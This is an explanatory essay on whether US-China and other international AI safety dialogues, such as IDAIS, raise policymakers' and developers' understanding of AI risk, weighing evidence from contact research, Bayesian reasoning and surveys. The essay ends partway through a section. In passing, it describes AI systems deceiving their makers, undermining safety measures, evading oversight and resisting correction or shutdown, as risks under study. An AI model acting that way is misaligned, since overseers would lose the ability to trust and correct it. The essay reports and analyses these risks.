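# Can International AI Safety Dialogues Raise Understanding of AI Risk Among Policymakers and AI Developers?

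## What are international AI safety dialogues, and what are they meant to teach?

International AI safety dialogues are meetings at which people from several countries discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Participants may be diplomats, computer scientists, company executives or policy scholars. The meetings range from formal talks between two governments to a few days of private conversation at an English country house. They have become common since 2023, especially between China and Western countries. Organisers often hope the meetings will lead to agreements. But many also think that, even without an agreement, officials and AI developers who take part or hear about the discussions afterwards should come away more worried about the dangers and better informed about them.

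### Three tracks

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks. Track 1 meetings are between governments. Track 1.5 meetings bring together private experts and officials acting in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 meetings are for private experts only. These definitions follow *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* from the United States Institute of Peace. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined "track two" in 1981 for informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations.

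The clearest track 1 example in AI is the official dialogue between the United States and China. The two governments first met in Geneva in May 2024. They did not meet again for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of the technology. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks, which by September were named the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The two governments also planned a channel for communicating about serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),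 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, in which the two sides would teach each other their methods for testing AI systems.

Track 1.5 is harder to illustrate with a meeting about AI alone. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) covers a session in Beijing in August 2026, the third in a series that began in 2023. Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, to discuss political trust, trade and technology. AI was one of several topics, and the stated interest was in collaboration, so this was only partly a safety dialogue.

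Track 2 has many more examples. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has long run a dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", and its organisers value the chance to explore a question before governments have settled their positions. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand at about the time of the Geneva talks. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counts twelve track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

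When officials take part, what they learn is already inside government, but they arrive with instructions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, the two delegations in Geneva expected different conversations. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Private experts can speak more freely, and Jennifer Staats, one of the specialists in the USIP guide, thinks the absence of officials sometimes helps a group get past an impasse. But what private experts learn reaches a ministry or a company only if someone passes it on.

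### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a track 2 series, bears more directly than most on what dialogues teach, because scientists lead it, it covers only safety, and its participants publish what they agree on. It began in October 2023, when four computer scientists called a meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop that first meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series. The research organisation FAR.AI housed the Forum until the second half of 2024, according to its page *Advancing global action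 to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum lists "shared understanding" among key global actors as one of its means of reducing catastrophic risk, so teaching people is part of its stated mission.

Most attendees are academics. IDAIS's published list of signatories also includes the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, who both signed at Beijing, and a researcher from Anthropic, who signed at Venice. A senior executive of the Singapore government's technology regulator also signed at Venice, which does not fit neatly with the definition of track 2. Eleven of the twenty people listed for the first meeting also signed at both of the next two.

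That first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and recommended "red lines", things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice in September 2024, the scientists worked on how to enforce the red lines, for instance by requiring developers to show strong evidence of safety before releasing a model above a set level of capability. They then presented the result to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

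The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted a change of tone from earlier statements, which had placed the dangers largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures. Afterwards, the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

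The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative have since hosted a fifth meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The university's Chinese-language notice, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), places the meeting at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026 and reproduces the declaration. The signatories expected people with very little technical capacity and no state backing to gain some of the cyberattack powers of states within a year. They thought biological attacks were not far behind.

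### Which risks

By London, the main subject had moved from what AI systems might do on their own to what people might do with them. Three kinds of risk come up at these meetings. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as in the attacks the London signatories feared. An accident is unintended harm that occurs because a system fails or its designers misjudged how it would behave. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. It can be the extreme form of an accident, in which training produces a system that pursues something other than what its developers wanted and hides this or resists correction. Researchers call this mismatch in goals misalignment.

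These risks differ in how hard they are to explain to a newcomer. Officials have dealt with criminals and terrorists before, so they can easily picture them with a stronger tool. Loss of control is harder because it requires explaining why software would work against its makers, and for years the argument was mostly theoretical. Delegations can also agree on wording while meaning different dangers. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, points out that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", the phrase may refer to protecting users, or to protecting domestic technology and national security from foreign threats.

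### The claim

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the clearest statement of what dialogues might achieve. It describes two possible effects as especially promising. Dialogues might raise "concern and understanding" among people around the world whose choices shape AI, leading them to make better decisions about its safety. They might also be a step towards the deeper cooperation that a treaty or a global regulator would need. The report is dated 31 October 2023, the same day that IDAIS gives for its Oxford meeting, which the third author, Fynn Heide, helped to develop. Because these claims come from people close to the practice, there is reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

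Guest and colleagues wrote their advice for dialogues that focus on catastrophic risks from misaligned AI. These would include people from at least American and Chinese institutions, because both countries lead in building powerful systems and their strained relations make them unlikely to share safety information unprompted. Most participants would have a technical background in AI, and none would officially represent a government. Guest and colleagues expected other kinds of dialogue, such as the British summit, to be useful too. IDAIS fits their description well, except for its sessions with officials and its recent turn to misuse.

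Almost no research on such meetings existed, so they reasoned by analogy from three cases. The first was the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms. The second was the Asilomar Conference of 1975, where biologists worked out safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, and the third was a series of workshops on AI ethics held since 2019 between Eastern and Western countries. They also drew on handbooks on track 2 diplomacy, which mostly concern violent conflict, often between groups inside one country, and on their own knowledge of AI governance, though they acknowledged having limited experience of safety dialogues. This evidence can support advice on how to run a meeting, but it can't show that an AI safety dialogue has raised anyone's understanding, so the "might" in their claim is warranted.

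### Four meanings of "raising understanding"

People who say that dialogues raise understanding may mean any of four things. The first is concern, which is how likely and how serious a person thinks a risk is, and how much priority they give it. The second is understanding in the strict sense, which is how accurately the person can explain how the risk arises, what the evidence is and what remains uncertain. The third is salience, which is how much of a decision-maker's attention the issue gets relative to other issues. The fourth is beliefs about what others believe, such as whether an American official thinks that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously.

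Suppose a deputy minister with no technical training attends a two-day dialogue, where a Nobel laureate tells her that AI may one day escape human control. She goes home frightened. Her concern has risen without her understanding improving, so she has no answer when a colleague asks how a program could escape anything. Within two weeks she is busy with a budget dispute, and AI is no more salient to her than it was before the dialogue. She also assumed throughout that the foreign delegates were reciting a script. An engineer at the same dialogue learns how researchers test models for deception and finds some of the evidence weaker than he had supposed. He leaves better informed and less worried.

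The engineer shows that concern and understanding are different things, since he counts as a success on understanding and a failure on concern. More concern is an improvement only where the evidence warrants it. A meeting that frightened everyone and explained nothing would be a poor result, even for people who think the dangers are grave. Guest and colleagues also worried that participants would remember how powerful AI is and forget the risk.

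Beliefs about others also matter, because American and Chinese developers might all be privately worried and still skip safety measures if each side expects the other to skip them. Common knowledge could help, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. To help create it, Guest and colleagues suggested publishing a summary after a dialogue, and a joint statement can send the same sort of signal.

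A small poll by Kimmel suggests that these outcomes don't always occur together. Seven former US officials with experience of government talks with China, and six people involved in track 2 work on AI safety, rated twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but disagreed about whether a government dialogue could make progress on them. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The track 2 group was more hopeful on nearly every topic and also found the topics more urgent. A poll that asked only how valuable the topics were would have missed most of this disagreement. The results are weak evidence, however, because the sample was only thirteen people recruited through one diplomat's contacts and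 referrals.

### From the meeting to the institution

For a dialogue to change the views of many officials and developers, the right people have to attend, learn something and tell others, and the institutions they tell have to act on what they hear.

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to pick people who already want to solve the problem and who have good connections to the groups the organisers hope to influence. That should make the meeting productive, but it also means that most attendees have little room to become more concerned. The many repeat attendees at IDAIS also suggest this. Most of any gain in concern would probably have to occur among the officials and executives who come for the second day, or among people who never attend.

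Participants may learn about AI or about one another. The diplomatic tradition is more informative about the second kind of learning. The strengths that USIP lists for track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues are mainly that people come to see the other side's motives and perceptions more clearly. Teaching a technical subject on which experts disagree is a different task, and a dialogue can succeed at one without succeeding at the other.

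Transfer means passing ideas from a dialogue to people who did not attend. It can happen through a confidential briefing, a memo, a speech or a newspaper article. The USIP specialists find that dialogues do best when they are connected in some way to the formal policy process. Guest and colleagues expected much of the influence to come from participants talking privately with their own institutions, which is plausible, but such conversations leave little evidence. Even when a meeting with officials is public, it can be hard to learn what was discussed. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who attended IDAIS in Shanghai, met the city's Party secretary, a member of China's Politburo. Concordia AI thinks Hinton likely raised risks such as loss of control, but the official summary doesn't list the risks they discussed.

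Ya-Qin Zhang has made the boldest claim about the dialogues' effect on institutions. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the announcement of the Venice meeting, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when writing their policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but is also one of the four conveners, and the announcement names no policy or official. Even if a regulation closely matched an IDAIS statement, it might have been written the same way without the dialogue, because ministries and AI companies also read the research, test the models and deal with their own security incidents.

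## How could a meeting change what its participants believe?

A participant in a dialogue might hear a new fact, lose an argument, work through a technical problem with a stranger, discover that two delegations use the same word to mean different things, or talk frankly over dinner. These experiences change beliefs in different ways, and they can fail to do so for different reasons.

### New information

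Much of what an AI scientist could say at a dialogue is already in published papers, so new technical facts matter most to the officials and executives who don't read them. Participants could also learn about the other side's practices, which are harder to look up. For example, an American engineer could learn how a Chinese developer tests a model before release. Participants also pick up clues that nobody meant to give. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that has funded several US-China dialogues, lists examples such as who attends, who defers to whom, and whether the others treat an eminent safety researcher with respect or ignore her. Participants can judge from these clues how seriously the other country takes AI safety, though they learn nothing from them about AI itself.

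Secrecy limits what participants can share. *Topics for Track IIs*, an issue brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that they might spread knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive capabilities, or reveal how capable their own country's or company's systems are. IAPS thinks that plenty of topics avoid both problems, including the ways a catastrophic accident could happen, lessons from outside audits, and technical details of tests for abilities that would help a misaligned system evade oversight. But the evidence most likely to surprise a sceptic, such as what a company's unreleased model did in testing, may be what the company's employees can't discuss.

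### How much a warning should count

Most participants can't check a technical claim during a meeting, so how much it changes their beliefs depends on how much they trust the speaker. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that trust matters.

Suppose a listener gives some danger a 10% chance of being real. A reliable speaker would warn of it with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not. An unreliable speaker warns half the time regardless. The listener thinks the speaker is reliable with probability 0.9. She should then expect a warning with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 if the danger is real, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23 if it is not. When the warning comes, her new belief is

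(0.10 × 0.77) / (0.10 × 0.77 + 0.90 × 0.23) ≈ 0.27.

If she had thought the speaker reliable with probability only 0.3, the two figures would be 0.59 and 0.41, and the same warning would raise her belief to about 14%, a gain of 4 percentage points instead of 17. Even if she trusted the speaker completely, her belief would rise only to 31%, so one warning shouldn't convince anyone who starts out doubtful.

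The warning also affects her trust. Because she thinks the danger unlikely, she expects a reliable speaker to warn of it only 26% of the time, against 50% for an unreliable one. Hearing the warning therefore lowers her confidence in the speaker, from 0.9 to 0.82 in the first case and from 0.3 to 0.18 in the second. A speaker who opens with the most alarming claim loses credibility, which matters most for a stranger, who has little to begin with. It would be better to begin with claims the listener can check. Founders Pledge suggests that participants ask one another how they could verify a statement, and that analysts compare what they hear at different dialogues with outside evidence. These checks may lower trust, and sometimes they should, because a rival may in fact be dishonest.

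A warning from a rival country's scientist can be less persuasive than one from a compatriot. The listener may suspect that it is meant to trick her country into slowing down while the rival catches up. If she thinks the rival would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, she learns nothing about the danger from it. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones, which may affect both what they can say and how foreigners interpret it.

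A warning can also count for more when it comes from a foreign scientist whose government wants to win an AI race, because that scientist has reasons to keep quiet about the dangers of racing. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and believes the scientist would speak up with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.05 if it is not. Hearing the warning should then raise her estimate to 64%. A foreigner may also have reached the same view independently, whereas compatriots often share teachers, employers and newspapers, so the fifth one to repeat a warning adds little. This independence is only partial, since AI researchers in both countries read many of the same papers. Whether the listener gives a foreigner's warning more or less weight depends on what she believes about the speaker's motives, which she can judge better over several days together than from a newspaper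 article.

### Argument and reply

At a meeting, someone who spots a gap in an argument can object, hear the reply and object again, which a reader of a paper usually can't do. This should help most where people leave part of their reasoning unsaid, which seems to be common. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's interview podcast into their premises. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. About 40% of the guests' definitions and about a third of their claims about cause and effect were implicit.

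Among guests on one podcast, optimists and pessimists about existential risk seldom disagreed about present facts. They disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, expects defences to develop alongside attacks, as they have with earlier technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The podcast's guests are not a sample of the people who attend dialogues, but if the pattern holds there, showing a sceptic what current systems do often won't address the disagreement. A good exchange would identify what the two people disagree about, and each could then explain the other's view better, even if neither had changed their mind. They may well not change their minds. Koçak and colleagues note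 that in an earlier project, opposing experts converged little after months of structured discussion.

Arguments stop changing minds when participants treat the meeting as a negotiation. Delegates who concede a point in a negotiation give something away, so they are safer repeating the official position. Guest and colleagues want organisers to encourage participants to search for the truth together instead. Facilitators can set the example by restating a participant's view to check that they have understood it before they respond.

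### Shared definitions and joint work

Some disagreements are partly about words. "Secure and controllable" AI, for example, has several meanings. Guest and colleagues add that subtly wrong translations of Chinese documents seem to have misled Americans about China's AI policy. They suggest hiring translators who know machine learning, or having experts from both countries write a glossary. Experts may learn more by writing a glossary than by reading one, because they have to specify which cases each term covers. According to Founders Pledge, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has helped both sides reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy".

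The United States and China may have more common ground on AI risk than their rhetoric suggests. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. Overlap was strong on the need to give users information about a system, although an older Chinese regulation used "transparency" in a slightly different sense. The team classified the texts through discussion, without formally measuring how consistent its members were, and gathered them in April 2024. Since then, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge, the Trump administration has avoided the word "safety". Shared definitions also wouldn't settle every dispute, because two delegations can agree on what "loss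 of control" means and still disagree about whether it will happen.

Joint technical work demands more of people. Someone who has to design a test for deception with a foreign colleague must understand what the test would detect and what it would miss. Guest and colleagues favour technical sessions partly because technical problems more often have right answers, and partly because working together may form habits that help in later policy talks. They suggest handing a question to a smaller group when a large one is stuck. They cite Jones, an experienced organiser of track 2 talks, who thinks Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock between their delegations because they share the experience of submarine service.

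Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Founders Pledge gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and can make it both safer and more useful. A company or government may therefore refuse to let its experts collaborate. Technical sessions also suit the participants who already know the most, and an official without a technical background may watch rather than take part.

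### Off the record

Confidentiality is supposed to help people say what they think. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, the speaker's affiliation, or who else took part. Chatham House, the London policy institute that gave the rule its name, sometimes holds events "off the record" when it considers the rule too lenient. A scientist covered by the rule can admit that a safety method doesn't work, or that her government is wrong, with less fear of being publicly identified.

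Guest and colleagues recommend the rule for unofficial dialogues, but concede that it may reduce accountability in harmful ways. Another drawback follows from the Bayesian example. An official who hears second-hand that "a Chinese expert" is worried can't judge the expert's reliability or motives, so she has less reason to change her mind. Guest and colleagues are unsure whether organisers should publish the list of participants, because publicity can give people credibility but can also expose them to political attack. One compromise is to name only those who would benefit.

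Conversation outside the sessions may matter as much as the sessions. Nearly every organiser and participant whom Founders Pledge interviewed stressed the importance of meeting in person, often mentioning the bar. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and are more likely to speak candidly outside them. Comparing the two may help a listener tell what speakers believe from what they have been instructed to say. These accounts come from people who run or enjoy such meetings, but they are plausible. However, waiting for an interpreter makes small talk laborious, and people who dislike drinking may miss the most useful conversations. Each side also usually expects the other to brief its government afterwards, whatever the meeting's rules, so careful participants will hold something back even in informal conversation.

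### What a facilitator can do

*The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976) distinguishes three kinds of contribution a facilitator can make, which Guest and colleagues adapt for AI. A theoretical input introduces concepts or findings that some participants may not know, such as a recent result on how models behave when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them. A content observation is a comment on what people are saying, for example that one speaker means a terrorist's use of a model and another means the model's own behaviour, so they aren't disagreeing. A process observation is a comment on how the discussion is going. Jones once broke a deadlock between two groups by pointing out that each was waiting for the other to act first, because each thought its own side's politics were messy and the other side's were orderly.

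Theoretical inputs teach participants the most about AI, but they are also the easiest to distrust, because someone has to choose which findings to present. A facilitator from an organisation that exists to reduce AI risk will probably choose worrying ones. Jones advises facilitators to treat everyone fairly but to state their own view if they have a strong one, rather than pretend to be neutral. Guest and colleagues add that facilitators should be open about why they took the job, because participants who later discover an undeclared motive will lose trust.

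It is hard to say how well any of this works. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, reviewed the workshops that Kelman and others developed, in which social scientists help people from societies in conflict to analyse it together. Participants are supposed to leave with a more detailed picture of the other side's politics, needs and fears. Rouhana found only anecdotal evidence that they do, and complained that practitioners rarely describe what they did in enough detail for it to be tested. Rouhana's work with Israelis and Palestinians, some of it with Kelman, also suggested that people partly "unlearn" what they learned once they go home, where everyone around them interprets new events from one side. A participant in an AI dialogue could lose her new insights in the same way if she returns to colleagues who are preoccupied with the race against China.

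### Does contact itself help?

Far more research examines what happens when members of different groups simply spend time together. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share goals, cooperate, and have the authorities' support. A meeting of scientists about a common danger comes close to satisfying these conditions.

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced, and 94% of the samples showed this pattern. The average correlation was r = −0.215, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in prejudice. Most of the studies did not assign contact at random, so some of the link may arise because tolerant people seek contact and prejudiced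 people avoid it. Pettigrew and Tropp thought this could not explain the result, since the experiments showed larger effects.

Later reviewers were less sure. Paluck and colleagues (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day later. None tested interracial contact among people over 25. The average effect was still reasonably large, but it was close to zero in the three studies where researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, reviewed 41 experiments with preregistered main outcomes and a total of 39,623 participants. Contact alone improved attitudes and behaviour by 0.08 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to raising a yes-or-no outcome from 50% to 54%. Programmes that combined contact with something else,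 such as job training, improved them by 0.13. In-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest.

Contact improved relations between the people who met more than it improved their views of the other group as a whole. In one experiment that Lowe describes, Iraqi Christians who played in football teams with Muslims were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims six months later, but their behaviour away from the pitch did not detectably change. This suggests that two scientists who meet at a dialogue may well stay in touch, but that their opinions of each other's countries will change less. Lowe also found larger effects for contact online than in person. Most of the online experiments were text chats across party lines, so they don't show that organisers are wrong to value conversations in the bar, but the advantage of meeting in person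 is less certain than those organisers think.

The larger objection is that all these studies measured prejudice or relations between groups. A participant could become less hostile to Chinese engineers without better understanding how a model might deceive its developers. Even within contact research, knowledge plays a small part. *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2008) compared three explanations and found that reduced anxiety and greater empathy each explained more of the effect than knowledge did, and the knowledge it studied was about the other group, not a technical subject. Founders Pledge chose not to rely on contact theory, although it is popular with organisers and funders, because disputes between states may have little to do with prejudice.

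Contact could still help indirectly by making people willing to listen. But liking someone isn't evidence that they are right. If two pleasant dinners raise a listener's trust in a speaker from 0.3 to 0.9, she will change her belief strongly in response to the speaker's next warning, whether or not the speaker deserves that trust.

### Whom to invite

Organisers want people who will keep to the rules, look beyond official positions and care about the problem. Such people often already hold the views the meeting is meant to encourage. Rouhana noticed this in the conflict workshops, where many participants had begun to see the enemy as human long before they came. The people with the most to learn about AI risk may think the subject is science fiction, or a pretext for holding their country back, and they have little reason to spend several days at a meeting about it.

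In the Bayesian example, a warning from a speaker whom the listener thinks reliable with probability 0.9 raises a belief of 50% by 27 percentage points, a belief of 90% by 7, and a belief of 1% by only 2. A committed sceptic would probably also trust the speaker less to begin with. If the aim is to raise concern, the best guests are therefore probably undecided people whom others respect. The calculation is different if the aim is to raise understanding, because someone can be convinced of a danger and still explain it badly.

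Guest and colleagues advise inviting both hawks and doves on the other countries, which should also make the group more credible to hawks at home. They say less about including people with different views of AI risk. Inviting a wider range of people also carries a risk, because one or two participants who came to score points could make everyone else more guarded.

Some people could attend because their institution sends them. Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact reduced prejudice slightly more in studies where participants had no choice about it. This hints that reluctant people can change at least as much as volunteers, though the finding covers only prejudice. Governments choose their own delegates for official talks and could in principle send doubters. A separate session for officials is another way to reach them, but the IDAIS scientists already had a proposal ready when they held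 one in Beijing, so the officials had probably missed much of the argument that produced it.

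## Do people change their minds about AI risk when they hear the case?

Some people do, and those who know least about the subject seem to change their minds the most. The evidence comes from a public lecture, a survey of AI experts, two long projects with forecasters, and experiments with officials on subjects other than AI. None of these took place at a safety dialogue, so their relevance here depends largely on how closely each audience resembles the people who attend one.

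### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of human extinction from superhuman AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from academics and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human data, and so may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

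*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave to the same survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies kept developing the technology largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of those ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

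Those who had heard less about the arguments beforehand were more likely to move up.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.) Familiarity had no clear link with people's first estimates, so a high starting point probably doesn't explain why the experts' estimates didn't move. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make better use of the objections raised in the conversation. That may be right, but it is based on two people who lowered their estimates.

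The audience was probably more worried about AI than most people, since they had chosen to attend a lecture on why everyone may die. Their median estimate before the talk was around 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since the 2023 question did not ask people to assume unimpeded development, and some from advances in AI between the two surveys. Unofficial dialogues also attract people who are already interested, so the lecture may be a fair comparison in this respect. It is a worse guide to how a sceptical official sent by a ministry would react.

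Social pressure could also explain some of the rise, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The survey was anonymous, but people answered it straight after hearing Soares argue for a high number, and they could easily guess which answer he hoped for. Kestin and Soares also report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. The rise is therefore very unlikely to be a fluke, but this doesn't show why people moved. To find out, the researchers would have needed a control group, such as people who took the survey twice without hearing the talk, or who heard an equally good speaker argue the opposite. They also didn't survey anyone again weeks later. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin was the moderator, so nobody independent of the event analysed its effect.

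The timing of one question may have exaggerated the pattern in the table. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known before it. Someone whose view had changed a great deal might decide that she had known very little, while someone who had heard nothing new might rate herself an expert. Some of the link between familiarity and change could then exist because the change in people's views affected how they rated their familiarity.

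The survey measured concern but did not test understanding. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had revised their beliefs and not merely become confused. But people could become more confident either because they followed the argument or because they liked the speaker. A few questions about how an AI system might come to resist correction would have helped to distinguish these explanations. It is a little worrying that people with little prior familiarity gained the most confidence, 0.80 points, from an hour-long event.

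Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 93% to 96%. Because so few people disagreed at the start, the share who agreed strongly is a better measure of change. It rose from 73% to 85%.

### What AI experts know about safety

AI developers differ from a lecture audience because they know the technology well. They don't necessarily know the arguments about its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

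Field asked the experts how well they knew several ideas from safety research. Just under half knew the alignment problem (how to avoid misalignment) well or fairly well. Only 23% knew scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) that well, and 21% knew instrumental convergence that well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which understates the experts' knowledge. In the detailed results, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little about it.

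Experts who knew basic AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from having read it and disagreed. If so, a dialogue that explained the basic concepts to developers could raise both their understanding and their concern.

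However, people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the concern may have come first. The safety researchers in the sample are both worried and well read, and could account for much of the pattern. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is also weak, at −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. And people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though most barely knew the term. Similarly, about 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard term in machine learning theory, but that doesn't mean they couldn't train a model.

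Field also tested whether reading a short text changed experts' minds. Each participant received one of four texts at random. The first, by Stuart Russell, one of the IDAIS conveners, summarised the worries about alignment. The second, an essay by Bill Joy, warned mainly about other technologies. The third was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction and served as the baseline. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

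Answers shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. Experts found Russell's text the most convincing, but it didn't clearly shift their answers more than the others did. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change. One group sees AI as a tool that people control, and the other sees it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

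The experiment was probably too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. Comparing final answers between two groups of 22 would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for five minutes of reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but could still miss a modest effect. The response rate was about 10%, so the sample may also contain too many people who already cared about the subject.

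The experts' complaints about the texts are more useful for planning a dialogue. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," one wrote. Others objected to forecasts that simply extended a line on a graph. Field also cites the researcher Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts, which suggested that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical arguments. A meeting led by computer scientists has an advantage here if they bring results and not only scenarios.

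### Months of argument

A lecture or a short text gives a sceptic little chance to argue back. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that gave sceptics months to do so.

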